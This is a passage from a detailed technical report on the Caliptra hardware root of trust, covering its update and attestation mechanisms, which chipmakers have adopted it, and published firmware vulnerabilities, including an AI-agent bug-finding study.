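If *b* appears in the log, the verifier can't rely on the other components' measurements in the leaf certificate, even though C is good. Measurements that the chip made with the stash command before B started are also in PCR31, where B could add to them but not erase them. For any other measurements, the operator has to restart the chip. The cumulative register shows which machines never ran B, so the operator can leave those in service.

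### Components that reset on their own

Other components in the chip also have histories, which can include resets as well as updates. A network controller, for example, might reset and reload its firmware while the processor cores keep running. The chip measures the firmware again after each reload, which extends the component's cumulative measurement even if the version hasn't changed.

The verifier probably knows about the updates, since someone has to issue them and can log them. It may not know how often the component has reset. Caliptra therefore keeps a *reboot counter* for each component, which goes up at every reset or update. CHIPS Alliance gives this example:

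| Event | Counter | Log entry | Firmware measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot | 0 | (0, A) | A |
| Partial reset | 1 | None | A |
| Hitless update | 2 | (2, B) | B |
| Partial reset | 3 | None | B |
| Partial reset | 4 | None | B |

The verifier receives the two log entries and the final counter value, 4. The entries show that the component loaded A at 0 and B at 2. Nothing else changed the version, so the component must also have loaded A at 1 and B at 3 and 4. The full journey is A, A, B, B, B, and the verifier computes:

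1. J0 = SHA-384(0 || *a*)
2. J1 = SHA-384(J0 || *a*)
3. J2 = SHA-384(J1 || *b*)
4. J3 = SHA-384(J2 || *b*)
5. J4 = SHA-384(J3 || *b*)

The verifier then compares J4 with the component's cumulative measurement. If someone had changed the reported counter from 4 to 3, it would have stopped at J3 and found a mismatch.

The counters therefore don't need a signature of their own. Caliptra's signed report on the 32 PCRs comes with a reset counter for each register, but CHIPS Alliance specifies that the signature covers only the register values and the nonce. The runtime firmware has separate commands for extending a PCR and for raising its counter. The chipmaker's code has to send both at the right times, and Caliptra can't record a reset that this code fails to report.

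### Updating the rest of the chip

In subsystem mode, Caliptra also takes part in hitless updates of other firmware. The MCU, which runs the chipmaker's platform firmware, receives the new images and can first give Caliptra a new SoC manifest, the signed list of firmware that the chip may run. If the MCU doesn't provide one, Caliptra uses the latest manifest it has.

To update its own firmware, the MCU puts the new image in a separate staging memory, where Caliptra hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. The MCU then sends Caliptra an activation command, as the boot-code specification from CHIPS Alliance describes. Caliptra clears the go signal, and the hardware interrupts the MCU's processor, waits for it to finish its current work, and resets it. Caliptra then copies the image into the MCU's memory and sets the go signal again, and the MCU's ROM starts the new firmware.

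The sequence in CHIPS Alliance's main specification does not hash the image again after the copy, so the chipmaker has to prevent other components from changing the staged image between the check and the copy. The chipmaker also has to make sure requests to the MCU can wait during the reset, for example by buffering them.

Other controllers may be handling customers' data when an update arrives, and a long pause could make their transactions time out. To shorten the pause, the MCU stages all the images first, and Caliptra authorizes them before any controller stops. Caliptra also compares each new image's hash with that of the firmware already running, so that only controllers with changed firmware need an update. The chipmaker's design determines how quickly these controllers load their new images.

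### Secrets that depend on the chip's history

Leaf keys depend on the chip's update history, so they can change when the machine restarts. This causes a problem for *sealed* secrets, which a security device releases only under set conditions. Caliptra doesn't seal secrets itself, but another device can use its leaf keys as a condition. For example, a TPM on the server's motherboard might release a disk-encryption key only if Caliptra signs a request with a particular leaf key.

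Suppose a CPU boots with version A of its microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The operator then updates it to B and then to C without a restart. The leaf key now depends on the journey A, B, C. The operator has also written C to storage, so the CPU will load C directly at the next cold boot. Its journey will then be just C, which gives a different leaf key, and the TPM won't release the secret.

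The chip has to prepare for this before the power cycle. It uses a *simulation context*, a DPE function that computes the public key for measurements the chip doesn't have yet. The chip requests the key for a journey containing only C and reseals the secret so that the TPM will accept that key. After the restart, Caliptra derives the matching private key and the chip can recover the secret.

Power could fail before the chip has resealed the secret. An operator could guard against this by resealing a second copy after every update or keeping a recovery key elsewhere.

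A change to Caliptra's own firmware makes the prediction harder, because every leaf key also depends on the runtime secret. The current firmware can't compute a different version's runtime secret, so it can't predict that version's leaf keys. CHIPS Alliance's solution is to install the new version with a hitless update first. The new firmware then already has the runtime secret it will have after the restart, so it can predict the leaf keys itself. This doesn't work for a new FMC, which can start only at a cold boot. Before such an update, the operator needs another way to recover the secrets.

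The 2.1 ROM also provides keys that stay the same through most firmware updates. They form a *key ladder*, with one key for each security version number. The ROM derives the ladder from the LDevID secret, and each step down uses a one-way function:

key for version *n* = KDF(key for version *n* + 1)

Firmware with security version 3 can compute the keys for versions 2, 1 and 0, but firmware with version 2 can't compute the key for version 3. The older, vulnerable release therefore can't decrypt data that a fixed release encrypts under its own key.

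After a hitless update, the ROM limits the chip to the key for the lowest security version that has run since the last cold boot. If a chip boots version 2 and the operator updates it to version 3, the new firmware can still read data encrypted under the version 2 key. It gets the version 3 key only after a cold boot, because the vulnerable version 2 release has already run.

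## Which companies have committed to Caliptra, and in which chips

An operator can use these functions only if its suppliers have built Caliptra into their chips. Many companies support the project in public, but a company can contribute to an open-source design for years without selling anything that contains it. The public evidence about each company falls into four grades:

- *Support*: the company contributes to the project or endorses it.
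- *Plan*: the company, or the project on its behalf, has announced that Caliptra will go into the company's chips, but has not named one.
- *Named product*: someone has identified a particular chip that contains Caliptra.
- *Shipping product*: customers can buy that chip, or a data center already uses it.

As of December 2026, neither AMD nor NVIDIA appears to have named a CPU or GPU that contains Caliptra. Axiado, a much smaller company that makes security chips for servers, has made the clearest claim to be shipping a product that does.

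These grades describe what companies have made public, which may be less than what they have built. A cloud company that designs chips for its own data centers doesn't sell them, so it has little reason to list their parts. Caliptra also takes up so little of a large chip that outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

### Dates that slipped

In late 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. In 2023, the project's speakers at Hot Chips said that several partners had products in planning but did not name them. The 1.0 specification came out only in March 2024. A month later, Shah reported that companies were building Caliptra into chips that would start to appear in 2026.

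Two years from a finished specification to the first chips is normal, because a chipmaker has to settle a large chip's design well before production. If a chip launched before 2026 lacks Caliptra, that is weak evidence that its maker doesn't plan to use it, since few designers could have included it in time. If version 2.0 takes as long as 1.0 did, the first large chips with the new subsystem will arrive in about 2027.

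The 2.0 specification of July 2025 contains the broadest statement of plans, in which CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design for themselves and for AMD's server chips. In the chip industry, an *intercept* is the product generation in which a new component is due to appear. The specification gives no chip names or dates, and the statement doesn't include NVIDIA.

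This is good evidence of a plan, although it comes from the project and not from the three companies' product pages. All three have seats on the committee that governs Caliptra, and AMD and Microsoft are among the specification's listed contributors, so all three would probably have corrected a false statement about their own chips.

### Google

Google has described Caliptra's role in its data centers in more detail than the other founders have. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra as one component of Titanium, the security chips, circuit boards and software that protect Google's servers.

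Titanium divides the work between two roots of trust. A separate Titan chip on the motherboard sits between the memory that stores firmware and the components that boot from it. It checks the firmware and can block versions that Google has withdrawn. Caliptra is inside the CPU, GPU or TPU (Google's AI processor) and measures what that chip has loaded. Google Cloud distrusts every connector, cable and circuit board between chips, so it also wants evidence from inside each chip package.

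Google wrote this description in the present tense in September 2024, and it lists Caliptra among the open-source projects that it both contributes to and uses. This may not mean that Caliptra was already in Google's servers, because in April of that year Andrés Lagar-Cavilla, a distinguished engineer at Google, told Shah that the company was still integrating Caliptra into its own chip designs.

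Google may have had an early chip with Caliptra that it never sold. One candidate is the Titanium offload processor, which encrypts data on its way to the network and to storage. Google Cloud writes that either Titan or Caliptra protects these processors, but doesn't specify which processors use which. More likely, the document describes an architecture that Google was introducing in stages. Google doesn't name a specific chip that uses Caliptra, so the evidence supports a plan and perhaps some early use.

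On 4 March 2026, Google reported in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that OpenTitan was in Chromebooks on sale to the public and that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, was making the first part. Google doesn't appear to have published a similar announcement for Caliptra. OpenTitan is an older project from which Caliptra's subsystem took its lifecycle controller, but Google uses it for the separate Titan chips, so news about OpenTitan is not evidence about Caliptra.

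### Microsoft

Microsoft promotes Caliptra more than any other founder, but it hasn't publicly linked the design to a particular Azure chip. In Microsoft's October 2025 post introducing version 2.1, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption and steady momentum" since the first release, but didn't name a chip or a manufacturer that had adopted the design, or say how many devices use it. Bryankel also wrote that more chipmakers were joining the community, which is evidence of support.

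Two months earlier, Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* described three pieces of security hardware in its servers. Azure Boost runs the cloud's management software on a separate controller, away from customers' programs. The Azure Integrated HSM stores and uses cryptographic keys inside the server. Hydra is a management controller with a built-in root of trust. Later in the post, Microsoft describes Caliptra as a root of trust for devices in general, but doesn't state that any of the three contains it.

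Microsoft's HSM appears to be separate from Caliptra. Kelly (2025) reported in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* that Microsoft was putting the HSM into every new Azure server that year, so if the chip contained Caliptra, the design would already be in use on a very large scale. But Kelly, who leads Microsoft's work on hardware security, shows the two as separate building blocks. In 2026 Russinovich likewise listed "open silicon roots of trust" among the technologies that work together with the HSM. Neither description rules out a Caliptra block inside the HSM.

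Hydra could cause similar confusion, because Microsoft introduced it in the same post as Caliptra. *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* (2022) describes Hydra as a chip that Microsoft developed with Nuvoton, with a built-in root of trust that supports DICE, the key-derivation scheme that Caliptra also uses. DICE is a public standard that any chipmaker can implement, so Hydra's support for it doesn't show that the chip contains Caliptra. The first Hydra chip is unlikely to have contained Caliptra, which was still a draft at the time.

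Microsoft also designs the Cobalt 200 CPU and the Maia 200 AI accelerator, both obvious places to use Caliptra. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have said publicly that either chip contains it. Microsoft's grade therefore remains "plan", based mainly on the "committed intercept" in the specification.

### AMD

AMD has the stronger published plan of the two founders that sell chips. The specification commits AMD's "server silicon products" to Caliptra, which could cover both its EPYC server CPUs and its Instinct data-center GPUs. CHIPS Alliance describes AMD as one of the two key CPU suppliers, so the phrase more likely means EPYC alone. Instinct doesn't seem to have a separate public commitment.

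AMD's own executives have been less specific. At the launch, Papermaster promised through the Open Compute Project that AMD would remain an active participant. In a later conference speech, he listed Caliptra among the open projects in which AMD plays a leading part, according to Converge Digest's *AMD's Mark Papermaster History Shows That Open Ecosystems Win*. He didn't mention a product in either statement.

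EPYC processors already have AMD's own hardware root of trust, the AMD Secure Processor (ASP). This small security processor inside the chip starts before the main cores and checks the firmware they will run. AMD markets it as part of EPYC's protection against altered firmware.

In May 2026, AMD (2026) published a list of vulnerabilities affecting the ASP and the technology that isolates customers' virtual machines. One was a group of registers without a lock, which could let an attacker with administrator rights on the server reach the chip's internal management network and possibly run code in the ASP. AMD fixed the vulnerabilities through firmware packages, which server makers pass on to their customers.

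Caliptra would limit the damage from such an attack but not prevent it. Its identity keys would be in a separate block, so an attacker who controlled the ASP should not be able to copy them. But in a chip that uses passive mode, the ASP would probably report measurements to Caliptra, so the attacker could report false ones from then on.

CHIPS Alliance expects a chip to have both Caliptra and a separate security engine, with different responsibilities and neither ranked above the other. AMD could therefore add Caliptra and keep its own security engine, the AMD Secure Processor (ASP). The ASP's continued presence is not evidence that AMD has dropped its plan to add Caliptra.

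### The case of Venice

AMD's newest server CPU, the sixth-generation EPYC known as Venice, is the chip most likely to contain Caliptra. It went into production in 2026, the year Shah had expected the first chips. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* (2026) lists three security improvements: post-quantum cryptography in the root of trust, FIPS 140-3 certification, and protected connections to other devices.

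Caliptra 2.x also offers post-quantum cryptography, but any other root of trust can offer it too. AMD could have added the standard algorithms to the AMD Secure Processor (ASP), and customers would have seen the same reported features.

The timing also makes Caliptra 2.x in Venice unlikely. The project's roadmap lists version 2.0 for April 2025, and AMD had Venice in production by July 2026. Fifteen months is a short time to add a new security subsystem to a server CPU, although AMD took part in the design and could have worked from early versions. A 1.x block would fit the schedule better. The only post-quantum feature in 1.x is the optional LMS signature on Caliptra's own firmware.

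AMD didn't mention Caliptra on the slides that introduced Venice and the Instinct MI455X GPU at its July 2026 launch event. Such slides are mostly about speed and cost, so the omission is weak evidence that the chips lack Caliptra. But AMD doesn't appear to have linked Venice to Caliptra anywhere else either.

If Venice doesn't contain Caliptra, buyers may have to wait for it until 2028, when AMD plans to release Florence, the next full EPYC generation. Variants of the current generation are due in 2027, but a chipmaker has less freedom to change the security hardware in a variant than in a new generation.

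### NVIDIA

NVIDIA is a founder of Caliptra and has a seat on its technical committee, but publicly it has only expressed support. At the launch, Paul Chou, its director of platform architecture and security, told the Open Compute Project that NVIDIA was working with Caliptra on standardized security protocols for confidential computing, but he didn't promise to put Caliptra in a product.

SemiAnalysis predicted in the subtitle of its article that every chip from Google, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA would include Caliptra, but the article gives target dates only for Google, Microsoft and AMD. It describes NVIDIA as having joined later. Nearly three years after the article, the Caliptra specification still listed only the other three companies as committed.

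NVIDIA has its own root of trust and its own system for checking it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how these work in the H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation. They read NVIDIA's patents and presentations, and experimented with the only open-source part of the system, the driver that runs on the server. When the GPU starts for confidential computing, the process is roughly as follows:

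1. The *Foundation Security Processor*, a small RISC-V processor in the GPU, starts through its own secure boot.
2. The driver sends it the firmware for a second controller, which manages the rest of the GPU.
3. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on this firmware and starts the second controller.
4. The driver and the second controller use SPDM to agree on a shared key, before the controller's main firmware starts.
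5. The GPU signs a report with its identity, firmware measurements and security settings.
6. Software in the customer's virtual machine checks the report before it lets the GPU process confidential data.

This system has much in common with Caliptra, including the name "first mutable code" for an early stage of firmware. But NVIDIA introduced Hopper in 2022, too early to use the finished Caliptra design.

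Outsiders can inspect only a small part of NVIDIA's system. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which processor signs the report. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is a security processor called SEC2, but according to one of the company's presentations, it is the Foundation Security Processor. The researchers concluded that this makes no difference to users, since both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust. Still, anyone who wants to know which code can use the signing key has to rely on what NVIDIA tells them, whereas with Caliptra they can look it up in the published design.

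The checking also depends heavily on NVIDIA, which offers three online services it calls its Attestation Suite. One checks a device's report, another supplies the measurements that approved firmware should have, and a third reports whether a certificate is still valid. A customer who uses all three gets the GPU, the expected measurements and the result of the check from one company. NVIDIA also publishes software kits that let customers build checks into their own programs. Caliptra would not remove this dependence entirely, because customers would still need the chipmaker's certificates and a list of good measurements.

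NVIDIA's (2025) glossary names another component, the Platform Security Controller, as the embedded security engine in some Blackwell-generation devices. The glossary also includes DICE and SPDM, so a verifier written for NVIDIA's devices already handles some of the standards that Caliptra uses. This would make it easier for NVIDIA to adopt Caliptra later, but DICE and SPDM work equally well with a proprietary root of trust.

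The Rubin generation extends NVIDIA's system from single GPUs to whole racks. At a confidential-computing conference in June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) explained how a customer could check dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single unit. They warned of attacks in which someone swaps a component or a genuine component answers for another. They also complained of inconsistent attestation across the industry, a problem Caliptra's founders had set out to solve almost four years earlier. Their summary of the talk doesn't mention Caliptra.

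Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* reports that the network processor has a hardware root of trust and SPDM attestation, but doesn't attribute either to Caliptra. NVIDIA may use Caliptra in a chip it hasn't discussed or in a future design. Until it names such a chip, buyers should assume that its GPUs use NVIDIA's own root of trust.

### Chips that manage and protect servers

Smaller suppliers have moved faster, perhaps because their chips are simpler and security is a large part of what they sell. Axiado's AX3000 and AX2000 are security processors for server motherboards that can act as the server's root of trust, run its management software and filter network traffic. In an undated product description, Axiado says that both chips contain Caliptra and are available to buy, along with two plug-in modules built around them. The company doesn't name a customer or a data center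 that uses them.

Axiado uses Caliptra 1.0 in passive mode alongside its own security block, the Secure Vault. The Secure Vault supplies Caliptra's fuses and memory and loads its firmware. It is also the only part of the chip that can reach Caliptra's mailbox, so it can filter every request. Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware before that firmware runs. Each chip gets its unique secret from a physically unclonable function, the preferred method in the specification.

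Customers can also configure the chip to bypass Caliptra and use the Secure Vault for measurements instead. When Axiado announced the integration, it called Caliptra an option. A server can therefore contain a Caliptra block but produce its reports without using it, so buyers who want the open design have to ask whether it is enabled.

Axiado also demonstrated its chip with servers based on AMD's Genoa and Turin, the two EPYC generations before Venice. The Axiado chip requested measurements and the AMD servers supplied them. This shows that a chip with Caliptra can check an EPYC server, but Axiado doesn't claim that the EPYC processors contain Caliptra.

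A second named product is the AST2700 from ASPEED, which supplies the management controllers on many server motherboards. According to ASPEED's *Server Management*, the chip uses Caliptra to protect its critical operations. That text is not on the company's main website, but ServeTheHome, a server-hardware news site, photographed the chip on a plug-in management board and also reported that it includes Caliptra.

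Software for the AST2700 is further evidence that the chip really includes Caliptra. QEMU, an open-source program that imitates hardware so that developers can test software without it, has boot code for two revisions of the chip. The code uses Caliptra's manifests to find and load the chip's firmware.

None of these sources gives the Caliptra version. The boot code refers to an "MCU", which could mean the second processor in Caliptra 2.x or any other microcontroller. The sources also don't establish that server makers were selling machines with the AST2700, so it counts as a named product rather than a shipping one, although it may well be shipping by now.

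If the AST2700 becomes as common as ASPEED's earlier controllers, it could put Caliptra into many servers before any CPU or GPU does. But Caliptra in the AST2700 would cover only the management controller's firmware, not what a GPU on the same board has loaded.

### Drives and other suppliers

Bryankel says Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop L.O.C.K., the key-management design for drives. None appears to have named a drive or drive controller that contains Caliptra, so their grade is "support".

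The community listed on the project's homepage also includes the chipmakers Marvell and Nuvoton, the drive-controller company ScaleFlux, the firmware company AMI and the engineering firm Antmicro, according to CHIPS Alliance. In 2024, Shah named Marvell among the companies working on Caliptra and reported that Antmicro was developing a security core based on it for RISC-V chips. Community membership again shows only support for the project. Some of these companies sell tools or engineering work and may never make a chip that could contain Caliptra.

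### Designs that support the specification

Many chipmakers buy some of their circuit designs ready-made, and several sellers now mention Caliptra in their advertising. Rambus, for example, offers a root of trust called CryptoManager, which Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs* describes as "supporting the Caliptra specification". Another catalogue entry, Design & Reuse's *Root of Trust for Use with the Caliptra Specification*, uses similarly careful wording.

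A chip that *contains Caliptra* includes the project's published hardware. A design that *supports the specification* may be a proprietary product that performs some of the same functions or works alongside a Caliptra block. The buyer may get compatible reports, but without the transparency of the open design.

PUFsecurity sells PUFrt, a product named after physically unclonable functions. Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon* presents PUFrt as a way to solve the problems of integrating Caliptra. A chip could contain both PUFrt and Caliptra itself, so the two products would not compete.

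Caliptra's founders didn't want proprietary versions. Kelly told SemiAnalysis that the firmware had to be open source and warned that extra functions would weaken the design. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a director at AMD, said Caliptra was no place for suppliers' "value adds". A cloud company that shares this view would not accept a compatible proprietary block as a substitute, but one that cares only about receiving reports in a common format might.

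### Intel, Arm and Amazon

Intel was not among Caliptra's founders, and its public position doesn't seem to have changed. ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance* lists Intel as a core member, but this apparently refers to the CHIPS Alliance as a whole, which doesn't require its members to adopt Caliptra.

Intel's absence leaves much of the server-CPU market without a commitment to Caliptra. AMD says it has 46% of server-CPU revenue, so its commitment would cover less than half the market even if every EPYC processor contained Caliptra. Intel accounts for much of the rest.

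Neither Arm nor Amazon is in the CHIPS Alliance's community list, and neither appears to have made a public commitment to Caliptra as of December 2026. Arm's absence matters less, because it mainly licenses processor designs to other companies, which choose the root of trust for their own chips. The AST2700, for example, has both Arm cores and Caliptra. Amazon's absence matters more, because it is one of the largest cloud companies. It designs its own server CPUs and builds its security around its own Nitro chips, so it has less need for a standard shared with competitors.

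### A condition for selling to Google and Microsoft?

Cloud companies could pressure reluctant suppliers by refusing to buy chips without Caliptra. After talking to several engineers at the 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft would do this for all processors, network chips, and memory and storage controllers in their data centers. The article gives no starting date and doesn't attribute the claim to a named person at either company.

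Google confirmed part of this in 2024, when Lagar-Cavilla told Shah that the company was working with suppliers to ensure that their chips included Caliptra. He listed CPUs, GPUs, network processors, management controllers and drives, which is nearly the same range as in the earlier report. He didn't say that Google would reject a chip without Caliptra.

In the specification, CHIPS Alliance also writes that the project aims to define functions that "must be implemented" in the chip of any device in a cloud platform. It gives the greatest urgency to CPUs and to devices that handle customers' unencrypted data. This goal doesn't bind any buyer. It also refers to functions, so a supplier could argue that its own root of trust already provides them.

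Microsoft and Google still use chips that are not known to contain Caliptra. In August 2025, Kelly listed Azure virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs as generally available, and other Azure virtual machines that use Intel's confidential-computing technology as in preview or development. Google also accepts some complete servers designed by other companies. Google Cloud routes these servers' management traffic through its own offload processors so that it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's security.

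The two companies can also assess proprietary chips through OCP SAFE, a program they set up with the Open Compute Project in 2023. Microsoft explains that approved outside firms review a supplier's hardware and firmware. The reviewers sign their findings, and a cloud company can check that a device's measurements match the firmware the reviewers examined. If Caliptra were already compulsory everywhere, the two companies would need these reviews less, but they would still want them for the rest of each chip's firmware.

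These examples don't rule out a future requirement, because most of the chips were designed before the 1.0 specification was ready. The chips of 2026 and 2027 will be a better test. If Google and Microsoft buy large numbers of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and those GPUs don't contain Caliptra, either there is no requirement or it exempts suppliers they can't do without. NVIDIA is the supplier most likely to get an exemption, since cloud companies compete for its GPUs.

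Google has pressed its suppliers to include Caliptra, and Microsoft probably wants its suppliers to do the same. There is no evidence so far that either company has rejected a chip for lacking it.

### Commitments and products in December 2026

"Not stated" means that the public evidence doesn't identify a version. The date is that of the main evidence for the grade.

| Company | Chip | Caliptra version | Grade | Date |
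|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data-center chips, none named | Not stated | Plan, perhaps some early use | April and September 2024 |
| Microsoft | Its own cloud chips, none named | Not stated | Plan | July 2025 |
| AMD | Server chips, none named | Not stated | Plan | July 2025 |
| NVIDIA | None | None | Support | October 2022 |
| Axiado | AX3000 and AX2000 security processors | 1.0, passive mode | Shipping product | Undated |
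| ASPEED | AST2700 management controller | Not stated | Named product | Undated |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | None | None | Support, through work on 2.1 | October 2025 |
| Marvell | None | None | Support | April 2024 |
| Nuvoton, ScaleFlux | None | None | Support | Undated |
| Rambus | CryptoManager, a design for use in other companies' chips | None, "supports the specification" | No evidence that it contains Caliptra | Undated |
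| PUFsecurity | PUFrt, a design for use alongside Caliptra | None | Support | Undated |
| Intel, Arm, Amazon | None | None | No public commitment known | December 2026 |

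## Flaws found in Caliptra's own code, and which can be repaired

An error in Caliptra's code can reach several companies' products at once. The security company NCC Group (2023) looked for such errors before the first full version was ready. Its reviewers tested, among other things, whether an attacker could corrupt the DPE's tree of measurements and whether the firmware cleared keys from memory after use. *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* lists 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team dealt with before publication. The 1.0 specification was still five months away, so the team could probably correct the ROM before anyone manufactured it.

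### The Mjolnir study

Three years later, *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents, language models that can read files and run commands, to search Caliptra and two other open-source projects for flaws. Many automated searches look for crashes, but a root of trust can fail without crashing, for example by accepting a request from the wrong caller. Some deliberate protections also look like mistakes, such as checking the same value twice so that a single disturbance of the chip's power can't make it skip the check.

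Each agent therefore gets a summary of the project's threat model, at most 90 lines long. The search has six steps:

1. One agent surveys the project and notes which inputs the code may trust and which odd-looking passages are deliberate.
2. Other agents each examine one source file and report possible flaws.
3. An agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewing agent tries to refute each remaining report from the source code.
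5. Another agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw in the project's own test environment, which for Caliptra includes a software model of the hardware.
6. The reviewing agent examines the test and rejects it if it alters or replaces the code in question.

A failed test doesn't rule out a flaw, because some flaws appear only on real hardware.

MacDonald and colleagues ran the search three times with each of three models on Caliptra's runtime firmware, about 12,500 lines of code. Caliptra maintainers then judged whether each finding was a real flaw, without knowing which model or method had produced it. Precision is the share of findings they judged to be real. In a separate test, two of the models searched an older release for 34 flaws that the project had since fixed.

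| Model | New findings judged real | Precision | Known flaws found, of 34 | Best single agent, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 of 24 | 100% | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 of 12 sampled | 83.3% | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 3 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

A single agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash, without Mjolnir's other steps, reached a precision of 66.7% to 78.6% on the runtime firmware, depending on its setup.

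The 100% is less reliable than it looks, because when more than one maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The main reviewer counted missing safeguards as flaws, while a second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. The authors settled the 26 disputes themselves and judged 20 of the findings to be real flaws. Leaving out the disputed findings doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the best single agent's figure to 81.8%.

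The authors are also close to the project. Four of the five did the work while at Google, which helped found Caliptra, and Lundin lists Caliptra as his affiliation. Trippel co-wrote the project's rules for contributions. These ties gave them the knowledge to write a good threat model, but a stake in the result.

The test on known flaws is better evidence of what such a search misses. The 34 flaws were in release 2.1.0 of the core firmware, and the project fixed them after the two models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes. Even the better model missed half of the flaws. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents first spotted 18, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of them. Each model made only one attempt, so part of the multi-agent search's lead over the single agent may be luck.

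### What the number of flaws means

Maintainers of the three projects confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware and nine in its code for the MCU. OpenTitan had eight, three in firmware and five in hardware. OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for roots of trust on motherboards, had ten. None were in Caliptra's DPE code, and the search didn't cover Caliptra's hardware code.

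The 37 findings include repeats, because different runs can report the same flaw. For example, the 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash cover about 16 separate places in the code.

Even so, 34 known flaws is a lot for a block that its founders kept small so that people could check it. A chipmaker that built release 2.1.0 into a chip in March 2026 would have included all 34, plus any undiscovered ones. But outsiders can't count the flaws in a proprietary root of trust in the same way, so these figures don't show that Caliptra is worse than its alternatives.

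They also don't show that the flaws were found because the code is open. NCC Group worked under OCP SAFE, which also arranges reviews of proprietary firmware, and Mjolnir's developers had inside knowledge. Both groups could have done much the same work on closed code. Open code does let buyers read the fixes and repeat the search. Attackers can repeat it too, and a run with Gemini 4 Argon on the runtime firmware cost about $31, so the project needs to search first. Mjolnir now checks proposed code changes in three root-of-trust repositories.

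None of the studies or advisories discussed here reports an attack on a chip in use. MacDonald and colleagues ran their tests on development machines, not on real chips. They counted missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only together with another attack, such as disturbing the power supply.

### A request without a check on the caller

One of the 34 known flaws shows why the agents needed the threat model. The runtime firmware accepted some mailbox requests without checking the caller's privilege or the memory address in the request. An early version of Mjolnir found this, and the project published it in July 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it as medium severity. (CVE numbers identify published vulnerabilities.)

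The check matters because Caliptra serves many controllers in the same chip, and some run less trusted firmware than others. A chipmaker can limit each controller to its own part of memory, but Caliptra can move data across the chip's bus. Without the check, a controller might use Caliptra to reach memory that it can't reach itself. According to OSV, the flaw lets an attacker inside the chip cause a denial of service, and any further harm depends on how the chipmaker has connected Caliptra.

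Four more of the 34 flaws came from missing privilege checks in other commands. The runtime firmware has over 100 mailbox commands, so a developer who adds one can easily forget the check.

### What an update can repair

How a flaw can be repaired depends on which of Caliptra's three stages of code contains it. The table lists the five flaws in release 2.1.0 that have published advisories, and one in the FMC that has no advisory.

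| Flaw | Location | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on the caller (CVE-2026-7328) | Runtime firmware | Medium | Update on the running chip |
| Faulty check of new MCU firmware (CVE-2026-5818) | Runtime firmware | High | Update on the running chip |
| Encryption tag that omits some data (CVE-2026-6458) | Runtime firmware | Medium | Update on the running chip |
| Wrong response to invalid startup data | FMC | Not rated | Update and cold boot |
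| Firmware can change after the check (CVE-2026-11835) | ROM | Medium | Corrected ROM, in new chips only |
| Debug permission not tied to one chip (CVE-2026-11836) | ROM and updatable firmware | Low | Update for the firmware, new chips for the ROM |

The most severe of these flaws let new MCU firmware bypass Caliptra's check during a hitless update, which undermined a main purpose of subsystem mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) traces the flaw to code that misread a function's result. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) credits an NVIDIA security team with finding it and lists releases 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as unaffected.

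Installing the corrected runtime firmware doesn't remove unauthorized MCU firmware that is already running, so an operator who suspects an attack should also do a cold boot. The chip won't reject the faulty release until the version counter goes up.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database describes the encryption flaw in *CVE-2026-6458*. Under some settings, the authentication tag left out the first data that Caliptra encrypted, so someone could change that data without the tag revealing it.

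MacDonald and colleagues place only one of the 34 flaws in the FMC. When the FMC received invalid data from the ROM, it exited normally instead of following the procedure for fatal errors. Like any change to the FMC, the fix requires a cold boot.

At least ten of the 34 flaws were wholly or partly in the ROM. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes one in ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. During a hitless update, an attacker could alter Caliptra's new firmware after the ROM had checked it. Caliptra would run the altered code but report the hash of the original, so a verifier would not detect the change. The attack works only if the attacker already controls the MCU's firmware and the chipmaker has not protected the memory that holds the update.

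Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM 2.1.2 as unaffected, but chipmakers can use that ROM only in chips they haven't made yet. For existing chips, the best defence is to keep attackers out of the MCU and, if the design allows, to restrict access to that memory. No company appears to have named a chip that uses Caliptra 2.1, so the fix may have come in time.

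In the debug flaw, Caliptra didn't check that a permission to debug was for the chip that received it. The ROM and the updatable firmware both contain this mistake, so the flaw needs both kinds of remedy. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, the severity is low because the random number in each request still prevents anyone from reusing an old permission.

### Power measurements of Adams Bridge

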